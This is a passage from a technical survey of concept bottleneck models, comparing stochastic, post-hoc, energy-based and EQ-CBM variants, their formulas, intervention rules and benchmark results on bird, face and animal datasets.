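The last term is meant to keep the dependencies sparse. In a normal distribution, a zero in the inverse covariance matrix means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. For instance, "yellow breast" and "yellow crown" might be related only through "primary colour: yellow". Vandenhirtz and colleagues cite the graphical lasso, which drives entries of this matrix to zero by penalising their absolute values.

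However, their printed formula has no absolute values, and neither does the formula for a later version of the model in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025). For example, if two logits have the same variance v and correlation ρ, the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix add up to −2ρ/(v(1 − ρ²)) without absolute values.

| Correlation | Variance | Sum as printed | Sum of absolute values |
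|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −44 | 44 |

Without absolute values, the printed sum rewards positive correlations and keeps falling as the variances shrink. The other two terms would not stop this, because an SCBM with vanishing variances is just a hard CBM with a finite loss, so training on the printed formula would drive the model towards tiny variances. With absolute values, the penalty pulls the correlations towards zero, as the graphical lasso does. The SCBM's experiments show useful dependencies, so the missing absolute values are probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula gets a different objective. The encoder in PyTorch Concepts has no penalty term.

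### One covariance for all images, or one per image

Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose two versions. The global version learns one covariance matrix for the whole dataset, and the amortized version predicts one for each input. The global version sets λ₂ to 0, which removes the penalty. It needs only 6,328 parameters for CUB's concepts, and a user can inspect the matrix once to see which concepts the model connects. In the amortized version, a linear layer that maps 512 image features to L needs about 3.2 million weights.

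A global covariance matrix assigns the same spread to a sharp photograph and a blurred one. Spread pulls a concept's probability towards 0.5. A mean logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 with no spread, but about 0.72 with a standard deviation of 3. To reach 0.88 on a clear photograph with that spread, the network would have to raise the mean to about 4. The links between concepts can also differ from image to image. Black wings usually go with a black belly on a crow-like bird, but not on a magpie, and a global matrix uses one value for both.

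By the same arithmetic, the variance of a single logit is a poor measure of uncertainty. If a concept is uncorrelated with the rest, a logit with mean 2 and no variance gives almost the same predictions as one with mean 4 and standard deviation 3, so both fit the training data about equally well.

A learned covariance can also include unnamed variables. Marcou and colleagues use the per-input version throughout and add 20 unnamed dimensions to the joint distribution to make up for concepts missing from the list. With their short list of 22 CUB concepts, the matrix grows from 22 to 42 rows and L from 253 to 903 entries. Correcting a named concept then updates the unnamed dimensions too. Users cannot interpret those dimensions, so the model gives up some of a bottleneck's transparency for accuracy.

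### What a normal distribution of logits can express

The covariance captures linear dependence between pairs of logits. It cannot represent the pattern from the previous section, in which an odd number of the three concepts is always true. In that pattern, each concept has probability 0.5 and any two concepts are independent, so the model can match the pairwise distributions only if all covariances are zero. It then gives all eight combinations the same probability, although four of them never occur.

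A covariance between concept logits can only approximate concepts that exclude each other. Suppose the logits for fur and scales both have mean 0, and one is always the negative of the other. The model still samples the two concepts independently once the logits are known, so it can produce an animal with both fur and scales.

| Standard deviation of each logit | "Fur and scales" | "Neither" | "Fur only" | "Scales only" |
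|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 46.1% | 46.1% |

Both impossible combinations become rare only when the logits are usually far from 0, which makes each coin flip nearly certain. To reduce the probability of each combination to 1%, the logits would need a standard deviation of about 40.

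When exactly one of three concepts is present, such as fur, feathers or scales, a normal distribution over their logits cannot fully represent this pattern, however wide its spread. The distribution is symmetric around its mean, so a draw that raises fur and lowers feathers and scales is as likely as one that lowers fur and raises the other two. Suppose the three logits share one mean and have a pairwise correlation of −0.5, the most negative that three variables can share. Even with the best mean and a very wide spread, only about 70% of the probability falls on combinations with exactly one concept. An autoregressive chain or a softmax over the three concepts can represent this pattern.

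The memory needed for the covariance also grows with the square of the number of concepts. For the 892 concepts that Vandenhirtz and colleagues use on CIFAR-100, L has 398,278 entries. The linear layer that predicts L from 512 features would need about 204 million weights, many times more than the small image networks in these experiments have.

### Accuracy before any correction

On CUB, the per-input SCBM predicts the right species for 69.87% of the test photographs, compared with 67.72% for a hard CBM and 69.60% for CEM. Modelling the dependence with a covariance adds about two points over the hard CBM, and the autoregressive chain adds 1.5 in the same tests.

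The SCBM's lead over CEM is too small to be meaningful, since repeated training runs of models like these typically differ by about half a point. The tie is still informative because the SCBM uses 0/1 concept values, while CEM's concept vectors can allow leakage. As with the autoregressive chain, though, CUB's per-species concept labels may favour the SCBM.

### Adding a covariance to a finished model

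Training an SCBM means training the whole network. Hoffmann and colleagues instead add a covariance to an existing CBM. Their post-hoc stochastic CBM (PSCBM) freezes the image network, the concept predictor and the label predictor. It uses the existing concept logits as the means μ and trains only a new module that outputs Σ, with the same three-part loss as the SCBM.

They tried two ways of training the module. The first uses the model's ordinary predictions. The second simulates interventions:

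1. For each training image, pick 20% of the concepts at random.
2. Set their logits to extreme values that match the annotations, close to a probability of 0 or 1.
3. Update the distribution of the remaining logits, using the covariance.
4. Compute the loss from the updated predictions.
5. Repeat this with 20 random selections per image and average the losses.

Averaging over many selections makes the gradient less noisy, but using more than 20 brought no further gain.

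The experiments use only CUB, with a small image network, ResNet-18, as the base. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise each intervention curve by its area, scaled to a maximum of 1, which is in effect the average accuracy over the whole series of corrections. In the table, the simulated user always corrects the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5.

| Model | Covariance | Label accuracy before corrections | Area, labels | Area, concepts | Training time |
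|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | None | 67.4% | 0.9551 | 0.9825 | 2.0 hours |
| SCBM | Global | 65.5% | 0.9671 | 0.9870 | 2.3 hours |
| SCBM | Per input | 68.6% | 0.9646 | 0.9860 | 2.3 hours |
| PSCBM | Global | 68.4% | 0.9680 | 0.9859 | 12 minutes |
| PSCBM | Per input | 68.7% | 0.9665 | 0.9859 | 11 minutes |
| PSCBM, simulated interventions | Global | 68.2% | 0.9704 | 0.9866 | 3.9 hours |

The global SCBM has the lowest label accuracy in the table, almost two points below the plain CBM. Its average concept accuracy is also lower, at 94.5% compared with 94.9%. The per-input SCBM beats the CBM by 1.2 points, a smaller lead than the 2.15 points Vandenhirtz and colleagues found. The shared matrix alone probably doesn't explain the global model's lower accuracy, because a frozen CBM with a shared matrix reaches 68.4%. The problem seems to come from training the matrix together with the rest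 of the model.

PSCBM's average concept accuracy is within 0.02 points of the CBM's because the means are frozen. Adding a symmetric spread around a mean moves the probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the covariance cannot change which concepts the model counts as present. It does change which concepts appear together in the samples, which is presumably how PSCBM gains one point of label accuracy. That gain is less than twice the standard deviation of the CBM's three training runs, and PSCBM's nine runs add little certainty because they reuse those three CBMs.

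The short training time helps only someone who already has a CBM. Training a CBM and then adding a covariance takes 2.2 hours, about as long as training an SCBM from scratch. If the added module is trained with simulated interventions, it alone takes almost twice as long to train as a full SCBM.

In return, the PSCBM with simulated interventions has the largest area under the curve for labels. It falls short of the maximum by 0.030, about a third less than the plain CBM's 0.045. But it overtakes the global SCBM only after about 20 corrections, and the PSCBM without simulated interventions also trails the SCBM over the first few. Few users would correct 20 concepts on one photograph, so the total area gives too little weight to the early part of the curve.

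The advantage also disappears when the simulated user corrects concepts in random order. The area for labels is then 0.908 for the global PSCBM, 0.909 for the global SCBM and 0.893 for the plain CBM. The version with simulated interventions gets 0.885, the lowest of the four, and its area for concepts is also below the plain CBM's. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their models outperform the CBM under random selection, but in their table this version does not.

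One possible reason is that every simulated intervention corrected the same number of concepts, about 22 of the 112, so the module never trained on the first one or two corrections. The paper suggests varying this number in future work. The model's performance also depends heavily on how much a correction changes the logits. If the simulated user sets logits to the 5th or 95th percentile of the model's own predictions, instead of the extreme values used in training, the area under random selection falls to 0.780.

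Hoffmann and colleagues propose PSCBM mainly for cases where there is too little data or computing power to retrain a model. They also consider its compatibility with the original CBM particularly valuable in regulated fields such as medicine. A hospital could keep a CBM that a regulator has already approved and recover its exact predictions by switching off the covariance. But with the covariance on, the model can give a different diagnosis even before anyone corrects a concept, so the approval might not cover it.

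## Energy functions over inputs, concepts and classes

The stochastic CBM's normal distribution links concepts in pairs and cannot fully express a rule such as "exactly one of fur, feathers and scales", but an energy function can. The function gives each complete combination of values a number, its energy, which is low if the values fit together and high if they clash. The energy-based CBM (ECBM) of Xu and colleagues uses an energy function over the image, the concepts and the class together.

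### From energies to probabilities

The Boltzmann formula turns energies into probabilities. For a combination v it is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{-E(v)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v'} e^{-E(v')}$$

The sum Z, called the partition function, runs over every possible combination and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, three combinations with energies 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Only differences in energy matter, so adding 10 to all three energies leaves the probabilities the same. If one combination's energy is 1 higher than another's, its probability is lower by a factor of e, about 2.7.

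For the rule about fur, feathers and scales, a model could give energy 0 to the three combinations in which exactly one concept is present and energy 10 to the other five. The permitted combinations then get 99.99% of the probability, compared with about 70% under a normal distribution over logits.

Adding two energy functions multiplies their factors e^(−E), so a model can use a separate energy function for each relation. An ordinary softmax classifier is an energy-based model in which the energy of a class is its negative logit. Its partition function has only one term per class, but in models with many combinations of values to sum over, the partition function becomes hard to compute.

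### The three energies of an ECBM

An ECBM learns one embedding for each class and two for each concept, a positive one for "present" and a negative one for "absent". An image network turns the photograph x into features, and three small networks compute energies:

- The class energy E_class(x, y) measures how well the photograph fits a class, using the features and the class embedding.
- The concept energy E_concept(x, c) is a sum with one term per concept. Each term measures how well the photograph fits "present" or "absent" for that concept.
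- The global energy E_global(c, y) measures how well a whole list of concept values fits a class. It does not use the photograph.

The joint energy is a weighted sum:

$$E_{\text{joint}}(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c\, E_{\text{concept}}(x, c) + \lambda_g\, E_{\text{global}}(c, y)$$

Each energy has its own training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Boltzmann formula gives to the true values. For the class energy this is

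$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_{\text{class}}(x, y_m)}$$

where M is the number of classes. This is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier. The loss for each concept has the same form, but its sum has only two terms, so the concept's probability is

$$p(c_k = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(E_{\text{concept}}(x, c_k = 0) - E_{\text{concept}}(x, c_k = 1)\big)$$

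The energy gap is therefore an ordinary concept logit. On their own, the class and concept energies amount to a standard image classifier and a standard concept predictor with conditionally independent concepts. The model's only direct links between concepts come from the global energy, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = E_{\text{global}}(c, y) + \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{c'} e^{-E_{\text{global}}(c', y_m)}$$

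The inner sum runs over every possible list of concept values c′. Xu and colleagues train all three parts together and weight the concept and global losses at 0.3 each.

### Negative sampling

With the 112 concepts and 200 species of CUB, the sum in the global loss has 2¹¹² × 200 terms, or about 10³⁶, which is too many to compute. Xu and colleagues instead sum over a small subset of the combinations, a technique known as negative sampling. Training then lowers the energy of the true combination and raises the energies of the wrong combinations in the subset. They also corrupt some concept–class pairs during training to make the global network more robust.

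A sum over a subset is smaller than the full sum, so the sampled loss understates the true one. Training does not directly raise the energy of a wrong combination that is never sampled, so that energy can be low by accident. How often this happens depends on how well the network generalises from the combinations it was trained on.

### A case with two concepts and two classes

With two concepts and two classes there are only eight combinations, so the exact calculation fits in a table. Suppose a photograph taken in shade shows either a Kentucky warbler, which has a yellow breast and a yellow belly, or a black-and-white warbler, which has neither. The energies are invented:

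- The class energy is 0 for both species.
- Yellow looks unlikely in the shade, so each concept has a concept energy of 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent".
- The global energy is 0 if both concepts fit the species, 2 if one does not and 3 if neither does.

All weights are 1. The last column shows the probabilities after a user confirms the yellow breast.

| Species | Yellow parts | Concept energy | Global energy | Joint energy | Probability | After confirming the breast |
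|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Breast and belly | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9.7% | 56.0% |
| Kentucky | Breast only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Kentucky | Belly only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Kentucky | Neither | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Black-and-white | Breast and belly | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Black-and-white | Breast only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Black-and-white | Belly only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.6% | 0% |
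| Black-and-white | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71.9% | 0% |

Conditioning on the breast means dropping the four rows without it and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 17.4%. The probability of a yellow belly rises from 17.4% to 58.8%, and that of the Kentucky warbler from 20.5% to 76.6%. In a standard CBM with the same concept energies, the probability of a yellow belly would stay at σ(−1), or 27%.

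The table also gives the probability of a concept when the class is known. If the bird is a Kentucky warbler, the belly is yellow with probability 65.0%. If its breast is also yellow, the probability rises to 73.1%.

### Prediction by search

An ECBM for CUB cannot list its combinations, so it searches for the one with the lowest joint energy. The search treats concepts and labels as continuous quantities and leaves the trained networks unchanged:

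1. Give every concept and every class a starting score.
2. Turn the concept scores into values between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and the class scores into values that add up to 1 with a softmax.
3. Mix each concept's positive and negative embeddings in proportion to its value, and scale each class embedding by the value of its class.
4. Compute the joint energy and change the scores in the direction that lowers it.
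5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scores settle, then round each concept to 0 or 1 and pick the class with the highest value.

In the toy case, a successful search finds the black-and-white warbler with neither yellow part, which has energy 0. If the search fixes the breast at "present", the lowest possible energy is 2, for the Kentucky warbler with both yellow parts. The published code runs interventions through the same search.

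The search returns a single combination, which may not contain the most probable label. Suppose one combination with a Kentucky warbler has probability 40%, and two combinations with another species have 30% each. The search returns the Kentucky warbler, although the other species has a total probability of 60%. The search can also stop at a local minimum of the energy. It passes through mixtures of positive and negative embeddings, while training uses only the pure ones.

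The search tends to push a concept's value all the way to 1 even when "present" has only slightly lower energy than "absent", so the values it returns are not the probabilities from the Boltzmann formula.

The weights in the search differ from those in training. Xu and colleagues use a ratio of 1 : 1 : 0.01 for the class, concept and global energies. They also give the last two weights as 0.49 and 0.004 relative to a class weight of 1, which is a different ratio. At a weight of 0.01, the global energy matters only if its differences are large. With the toy case's energies, confirming the breast would leave the probability of a yellow belly at 27%.

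### Conditional probabilities, as printed and as corrected

Xu and colleagues also use the energies to explain what the model has learned about a class. One quantity is p(c_k | y), such as the probability that a Kentucky warbler has a yellow belly. Another is p(c_k | c_j, y), the same probability once a second concept is known. They derive both from the probability of a full concept list given the class:

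$$p(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{p(y)} \sum_x p(x)\; p(y \mid c) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x)$$

The sum runs over the images. Adding up p(c | y) over all the other concepts gives p(c_k | y), and dividing p(c_k, c_j | y) by p(c_j | y) gives p(c_k | c_j, y).

Four of the paper's propositions contain an error in p(y | c). Their denominators add up the energies themselves, without the exponentials. The paper's appendix has the correct form:

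$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{e^{-E_{\text{global}}(c, y)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_{\text{global}}(c, y_m)}}$$

In the toy case, a bird with a yellow breast and belly has global energy 0 as a Kentucky warbler and 3 as a black-and-white warbler. The correct formula gives probabilities of 95.3% and 4.7%. The printed formula gives 1/3 and about 0.02, which do not add up to 1. If both energies were 5 lower, the correct formula would give the same probabilities, but the printed one would give negative numbers.

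The propositions also replace each p(c_k | x) with e^(−E) and leave out its normaliser. Using a "proportional to" sign does not justify this, because the normaliser differs between images and sits inside the sum over images. The correct factor is e^(−E) divided by the sum of the e^(−E) terms for the concept being present and absent.

Another proposition in the appendix gives the label's probability once one concept is known. It sums p(y | x, c) over the other concepts with equal weight, although some of their values are much more likely than others. In the toy case, equal weights give the Kentucky warbler a probability of 72.6% after the breast is confirmed, instead of 76.6%. The correct method is to condition on the joint energies, as in the table.

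Even when corrected, the formula for p(c | y) multiplies separate concept probabilities for each image, so it brings back the conditional independence that the joint energy was meant to replace. It also omits the direct link from image to class, which the model uses for prediction.

In the experiments, Xu and colleagues computed these quantities with a "hard" version that yields 0/1 results. Their code works from saved lists of true and predicted concepts and classes, so the calculation is apparently just counting. If the model identifies 30 photographs as Kentucky warblers and assigns a yellow belly to 27 of them, the estimate is 90%. The same counting works for any CBM, and the paper shows the same charts for a CBM and a CEM.

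For the black-and-white warbler, the estimates differ from the true values by 0.003 on average for pairs of concepts, and by 0.010 for one concept given another. These errors are small, but CUB labels concepts per species, so the labels contain no dependence between concepts within a species for the model to learn.

### Results on birds, faces and animals

Xu and colleagues compared ECBM with earlier models on three datasets, with five training runs each and a large image network, ResNet-101.

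| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Overall concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 96.4% | 36.4% | 75.9% |
| | ProbCBM (copied) | 94.6% | 36.0% | 71.8% |
| | CEM | 96.5% | 39.6% | 79.6% |
| | ECBM | 97.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| CelebA | CBM | 83.7% | 38.1% | 24.6% |
| | ProbCBM | 86.7% | 47.3% | 29.9% |
| | CEM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 33.0% |
| | ECBM | 87.6% | 47.8% | 34.3% |
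| AwA2 | CBM | 97.9% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| | ProbCBM (copied) | 95.9% | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| | CEM | 97.8% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| | ECBM | 97.9% | 85.4% | 91.2% |

The ProbCBM figures for CUB and AwA2 come from the ProbCBM paper, which used a smaller network and only 45 of AwA2's 85 concepts, so they are not a fair comparison. The label accuracies match that paper's main results, but the concept accuracies are 1.0 and 1.6 points lower.

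ECBM's largest gain by far is in overall concept accuracy on CUB, where it reaches 71.3% compared with 39.6% for CEM. Little of this gain seems to come from the joint energy. Xu and colleagues varied the three weights one at a time, and overall concept accuracy was 67.9% or 68.0% at each of the 14 other settings, including global weights of 0.0001 (a hundredth of the chosen value) and 1. The global energy could therefore account for about three of the 32 points, and even those appear only at the chosen setting.

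Training probably explains most of the rest. The global network receives the true concepts during training, so it can affect the concept energies only through the embeddings they share. But the hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues, which was trained for longer, also reached 68.0% on CUB without any links between concepts. Although the two papers used different set-ups, the match suggests that the CBM and CEM in this comparison may have been undertrained as concept predictors.

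Xu and colleagues also tested parts of the model separately. The black-box model in the last row has no concepts.

| Version | CUB, all concepts right | CUB, label | CelebA, label | AwA2, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direct link from image to class | – | 82.5% | 26.5% | 90.9% |
| Without the direct link | 68.0% | 72.6% | 17.5% | 90.5% |
| Full ECBM | 71.3% | 81.2% | 34.3% | 91.2% |
| Black-box model | – | 82.6% | 29.1% | 92.9% |

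On CUB, the direct link alone predicts the label better than the full model, and without the link, label accuracy falls below that of the plain CBM. Most of ECBM's label accuracy on CUB therefore comes from the direct link and not the concepts, which makes the concepts less useful as an explanation. On CelebA, the full model is clearly more accurate than either part alone.

On TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with changed backgrounds, ECBM reached 58.4% label accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the best CBM. Xu and colleagues took the CBM figures from Koh and colleagues, so the difference may partly come from the choice of image network.

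### Corrections to an ECBM

In the intervention tests, ECBM had higher concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy than the other models at every share of corrected concepts, but lower label accuracy than CBM and CEM. Xu and colleagues explain that CBM and CEM have strict bottlenecks, so correcting a few concepts can greatly improve label accuracy. They add that their CEM, unlike ECBM, used RandInt, which prepares a model for interventions by simulating them in training. They also say that label accuracy is not ECBM's main purpose.

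The first explanation fits the weights. A correction changes the label only through the global energy, which has a weight of 0.01. The class energy, which links the input directly to the label, has a weight of 1 and does not respond to corrections. If the class energy is 3 units lower for the wrong species than for the right one, the global energy must be more than 300 units lower for the right one to overturn the mistake, even when every concept is correct.

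### EQ-CBM

*EQ-CBM* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses energies to describe the uncertainty of individual concepts, which makes it closer to ProbCBM than to ECBM. It has a separate energy function for each concept and none that links concepts, so correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged.

Like ProbCBM, the model predicts a normal distribution for each concept and draws a 16-dimensional vector from it. It replaces ProbCBM's two anchors with two reference vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The Q in the model's name refers to these quantised vectors. During training, the "present" vector moves 5% of the way towards the drawn vector each time an image has the concept, so it becomes a running average of the vectors drawn for those images. The "absent" vector is updated in the same way on images without the concept.

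An energy network then compares the drawn vector with the two reference vectors and outputs two numbers, e⁺ and e⁻. A softmax over them gives the concept probability. The label predictor, a single linear layer, receives whichever reference vector fits better. Because the two vectors are fixed, it gets one bit per concept, as in a hard CBM. This allows less leakage than CEM's mixed embeddings do.

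The two numbers also have a second use, which comes from joint energy-based models. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains, these models reuse a classifier's logits to define a probability density over inputs, which is proportional to the sum of the exponentiated logits. The logarithm of that sum is the log-sum-exp:

$$\mathrm{LSE}(e) = \log\big(e^{\,e^+} + e^{\,e^-}\big)$$

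Adding 2 to both e⁺ and e⁻ leaves the concept probability unchanged but raises the LSE by 2. The difference between them can therefore indicate the concept's value, while their overall level indicates how typical the drawn vector is.

Training the overall level again requires a partition function, which is now an integral over all vectors. Kim, Ahn and colleagues avoid computing it by generating negative examples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each example starts as random noise and takes 20 steps that follow the energy gradient, with fresh noise added at each step. The loss then lowers the energy of the drawn vectors and raises that of the negative examples.

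The printed loss needs two corrections. The paper defines the energy as LSE in its algorithm but as minus LSE in a formula, and with the minus sign the loss pushes both energies in the wrong direction. The loss also includes a penalty to keep the energies from diverging, but the penalty is printed as the square of their sum. If one energy is +t and the other is −t, the sum is 0 and the loss falls without limit as t grows. Squaring each energy separately would prevent this.

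The uncertainty score in EQ-CBM is

$$u = \frac{1}{e^{\,\mathrm{LSE}(e) - \mathrm{mean}(e)} - 1}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the overall level, so only the gap between e⁺ and e⁻ remains, and that gap also determines the concept probability p. With a little algebra, the score becomes

$$u = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{1 - \sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A concept probability of 0.5 always gives an uncertainty of 1, 0.9 gives 0.43 and 0.99 gives 0.11, so the score adds no information beyond the probability. In the paper's examples, shaded or hidden parts of birds get high uncertainty, which means their probabilities are closer to 0.5.

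### How EQ-CBM compares

Kim, Ahn and colleagues retrained the earlier models with a medium-sized image network, ResNet-34, and five random seeds. "Bool-CBM" is a hard CBM.

| Model | CUB, concepts | CUB, label | CelebA, label | AwA2, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bool-CBM | 96.2% | 72.5% | 33.9% | 94.9% |
| ProbCBM | 95.6% | 76.3% | 34.5% | 92.5% |
| CEM | 96.2% | 79.0% | 42.6% | 95.7% |
| ECBM | 96.5% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 94.6% |
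| EQ-CBM | 96.6% | 79.3% | 56.6% | 96.0% |

In this comparison, ECBM loses its lead over CEM in label accuracy, with CEM ahead by 1.9 points on CUB, 7.6 on CelebA and 1.2 on AwA2. ProbCBM reaches 76.3% on CUB, well above the 71.8% that Xu and colleagues copied. The comparison omits overall concept accuracy, so it does not test ECBM's largest reported gain.

EQ-CBM's lead over CEM is within the margin of error on CUB and AwA2. On CelebA it is 14 points, but that result is hard to interpret because the six concepts used in the experiment must determine the class. EQ-CBM's label predictor receives one bit per concept, and the model reached 100% label accuracy once all six concepts were corrected.

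Bool-CBM's concept accuracy on CelebA is 90.3%, so however its errors are distributed, it predicts all six concepts correctly on at least 42% of the images, yet it predicts the correct label on only 33.9%. So either its label predictor often fails even when the concepts are correct, or the models did not all predict the same classes. Either would inflate EQ-CBM's lead.

On CUB, leaving out the energy part of the model lowered label accuracy from 79.3% to 78.3% and concept accuracy from 96.6% to 95.5%. Leaving out the random draw lowered label accuracy to 78.7%, and leaving out the running averages lowered it to 23.7%. The stored vectors therefore matter far more for label accuracy than the energies do.

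EQ-CBM also had the highest label accuracy in the intervention tests. It reached 100% on AwA2 with every concept corrected, which is easy because the full concept list determines the class there, as it does on CUB. In a separate test, models trained on ordinary CUB photographs classified birds on black or random backgrounds. EQ-CBM was again the most accurate, with ProbCBM slightly behind on black backgrounds.

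### Energies for generating images

Later energy-based variants generate images instead of classifying them. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) add concepts to StyleGAN2 in *CoCo-Bot*. StyleGAN2 is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of a face. They train one energy function for each of eight concepts and add the functions up. To generate a smiling face without makeup, they give "smile" a weight of 1 and "makeup" a weight of −0.001, then move the latent vector step by step towards lower total energy.

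The total energy is a sum over concepts, so it contains no term that links two of them. Training uses a diffusion-based method that learns the gradient of the energy from noisy latent vectors, so it needs neither the partition function nor Langevin sampling. The generated faces matched the requested concepts 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for an earlier method that also passes unnamed visual features to the generator. Image quality was nearly equal. A later version of the paper is titled *CoBELa*.

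*Energy-Based Conceptual Diffusion Model* is closer to ECBM. It defines a joint energy over an instruction, a list of concepts and a generated image, and combines this energy with a pretrained diffusion model. If a generated nighthawk has a black crown, a user can correct the image by changing the concept to "brown crown".

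## How one correction changes the other concepts

After a correction, an autoregressive CBM reweights its samples, and an energy-based CBM searches again with the corrected value fixed. In the stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the concept logits follow a joint normal distribution, so a formula directly gives the new distribution of the remaining logits. But the formula requires a logit for each corrected concept, and the user says only "present" or "absent". How the model converts that answer into a logit determines how much the other concepts change.

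### The update for a normal distribution

Let η₁ be the logit for "yellow breast" and η₂ the logit for "yellow belly", with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance s. Subtract from η₂ the part that depends linearly on η₁:

$$r = \eta_2 - \frac{s}{v_1}\,\eta_1$$

The covariance of r and η₁ is s − (s/v₁)v₁ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the value of η₁ carries no information about r. If η₁ takes the value η₁′, then η₂ = r + (s/v₁)η₁′, which is normal with

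$$\text{mean } \mu_2 + \frac{s}{v_1}(\eta_1' - \mu_1), \qquad \text{variance } v_2 - \frac{s^2}{v_1}$$

With many concepts, S stands for the corrected ones and R for the rest, and matrices replace the ratios:

$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta_S' - \mu_S), \qquad \bar\Sigma_{RR} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}$$

The inverse matrix prevents double counting. Suppose all variances are 1 and breast, throat and belly have covariances of 0.8 with one another. Correcting the breast alone shifts the belly by 0.8 times the breast's shift. If the user corrects breast and throat together, each contributes only 0.44 times its own shift, because the two corrections carry largely the same information.

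Suppose the breast logit has mean −1 and the belly logit −0.5, both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.8. At these means, the probability is 27% for a yellow breast and 38% for a yellow belly. Each unit that a correction adds to the breast logit raises the belly logit's mean by 0.8. The belly logit's variance falls from 1 to 0.36 whether the user's answer is expected or surprising, because the formula for the new covariance does not contain η′.

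### Turning "present" into a logit

A probability of 1 has an infinite logit, which would make the belly's logit infinite too. The model needs a finite value instead, and Hoffmann and colleagues compare four ways to choose it, which they call intervention strategies. The table applies them to the example, assuming that the 95th percentile of the breast logits is 2.

| Strategy | Breast logit after "present" | Mean belly logit | Belly probability at that logit |
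|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Confidence region, 99% | 1.58 | 1.56 | 83% |
| Empirical percentile: the 95th percentile of the model's logits | 2 | 1.9 | 87% |
| Simple percentile: the logit of a 95% probability | 2.94 | 2.66 | 93% |
| Hard: the logit of 1 − ε, here with ε = 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.83 | 99.7% |

In a standard CBM, ε is a numerical detail. Here it determines how much the belly changes.

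Koh and colleagues' percentile rule has a different weakness. When the user confirms a concept the model already predicts, the rule can make a related concept less likely. Suppose the model gives the breast a logit of 2.5, and the 95th percentile is 2. Confirming the breast then lowers its logit by 0.5, and the belly's mean falls by 0.4. If the belly's logit was 1, its probability drops from 73% to 65%.

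Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore set two requirements. A correction should never make the corrected concept less likely, and it should not move that concept's logit so far that it overrides the model's own predictions for the other concepts.

### The confidence-region rule

Their rule limits the new logits to a region that the model considers plausible. The region contains every η_S for which

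$$(\eta_S - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma_{SS}^{-1} (\eta_S - \mu_S) \le \chi^2_{d,\,0.99}$$

where d is the number of corrected concepts and the right-hand side is the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The paper writes the left-hand side as −2 times a log-likelihood ratio, which for a normal distribution is the same quantity. Each logit may only rise if its concept is present and only fall if it is absent. Within these limits, a numerical solver picks the logits that make the user's answers most probable.

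When only one concept is corrected, no search is needed because the best point lies at the edge of the region. The threshold is 6.635, so the breast logit moves up by √6.635 = 2.576 standard deviations, from −1 to 1.576. The belly's mean logit rises by 0.8 × 2.576 = 2.06, to 1.56, and its probability at the mean logit rises from about 38% to about 83%. When the model samples, it averages over the belly's remaining spread, which gives 40% before the correction and 81% after.

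The chosen logit serves only to update the other concepts. For the corrected concept itself, the label predictor receives the user's 0 or 1.

The rule changes the other concepts more than conditioning on the answer would. In an SCBM, a concept can be present even when its logit is low, so "present" is fairly weak evidence of a high logit. Conditioning on the answer means weighting each sampled pair of logits by σ(η₁), much like the importance weights of the autoregressive CBM. In the example, this raises the average breast logit only from −1 to about −0.4 and the belly's probability from 40% to about 49%. If the learned distribution were exactly right, the rule's 81% would be far too high. The larger change can still help where the covariance understates how closely the concepts go together.

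### Testing the rule

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested their rule against the percentile rule on CUB, correcting the most uncertain concepts first. Accuracy improved with corrections under both rules, and the confidence region gave better accuracy curves for both concepts and labels. Changing the confidence level made little difference, though higher levels did slightly better. The level matters more in the example above, since 90% would give the belly a probability of 69%.

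Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with all four strategies and found no single best one. The table shows the area under the label-accuracy curve for SCBMs on CUB, scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Strategy | Shared covariance, most uncertain first | Per-input covariance, most uncertain first | Shared covariance, random order | Per-input covariance, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
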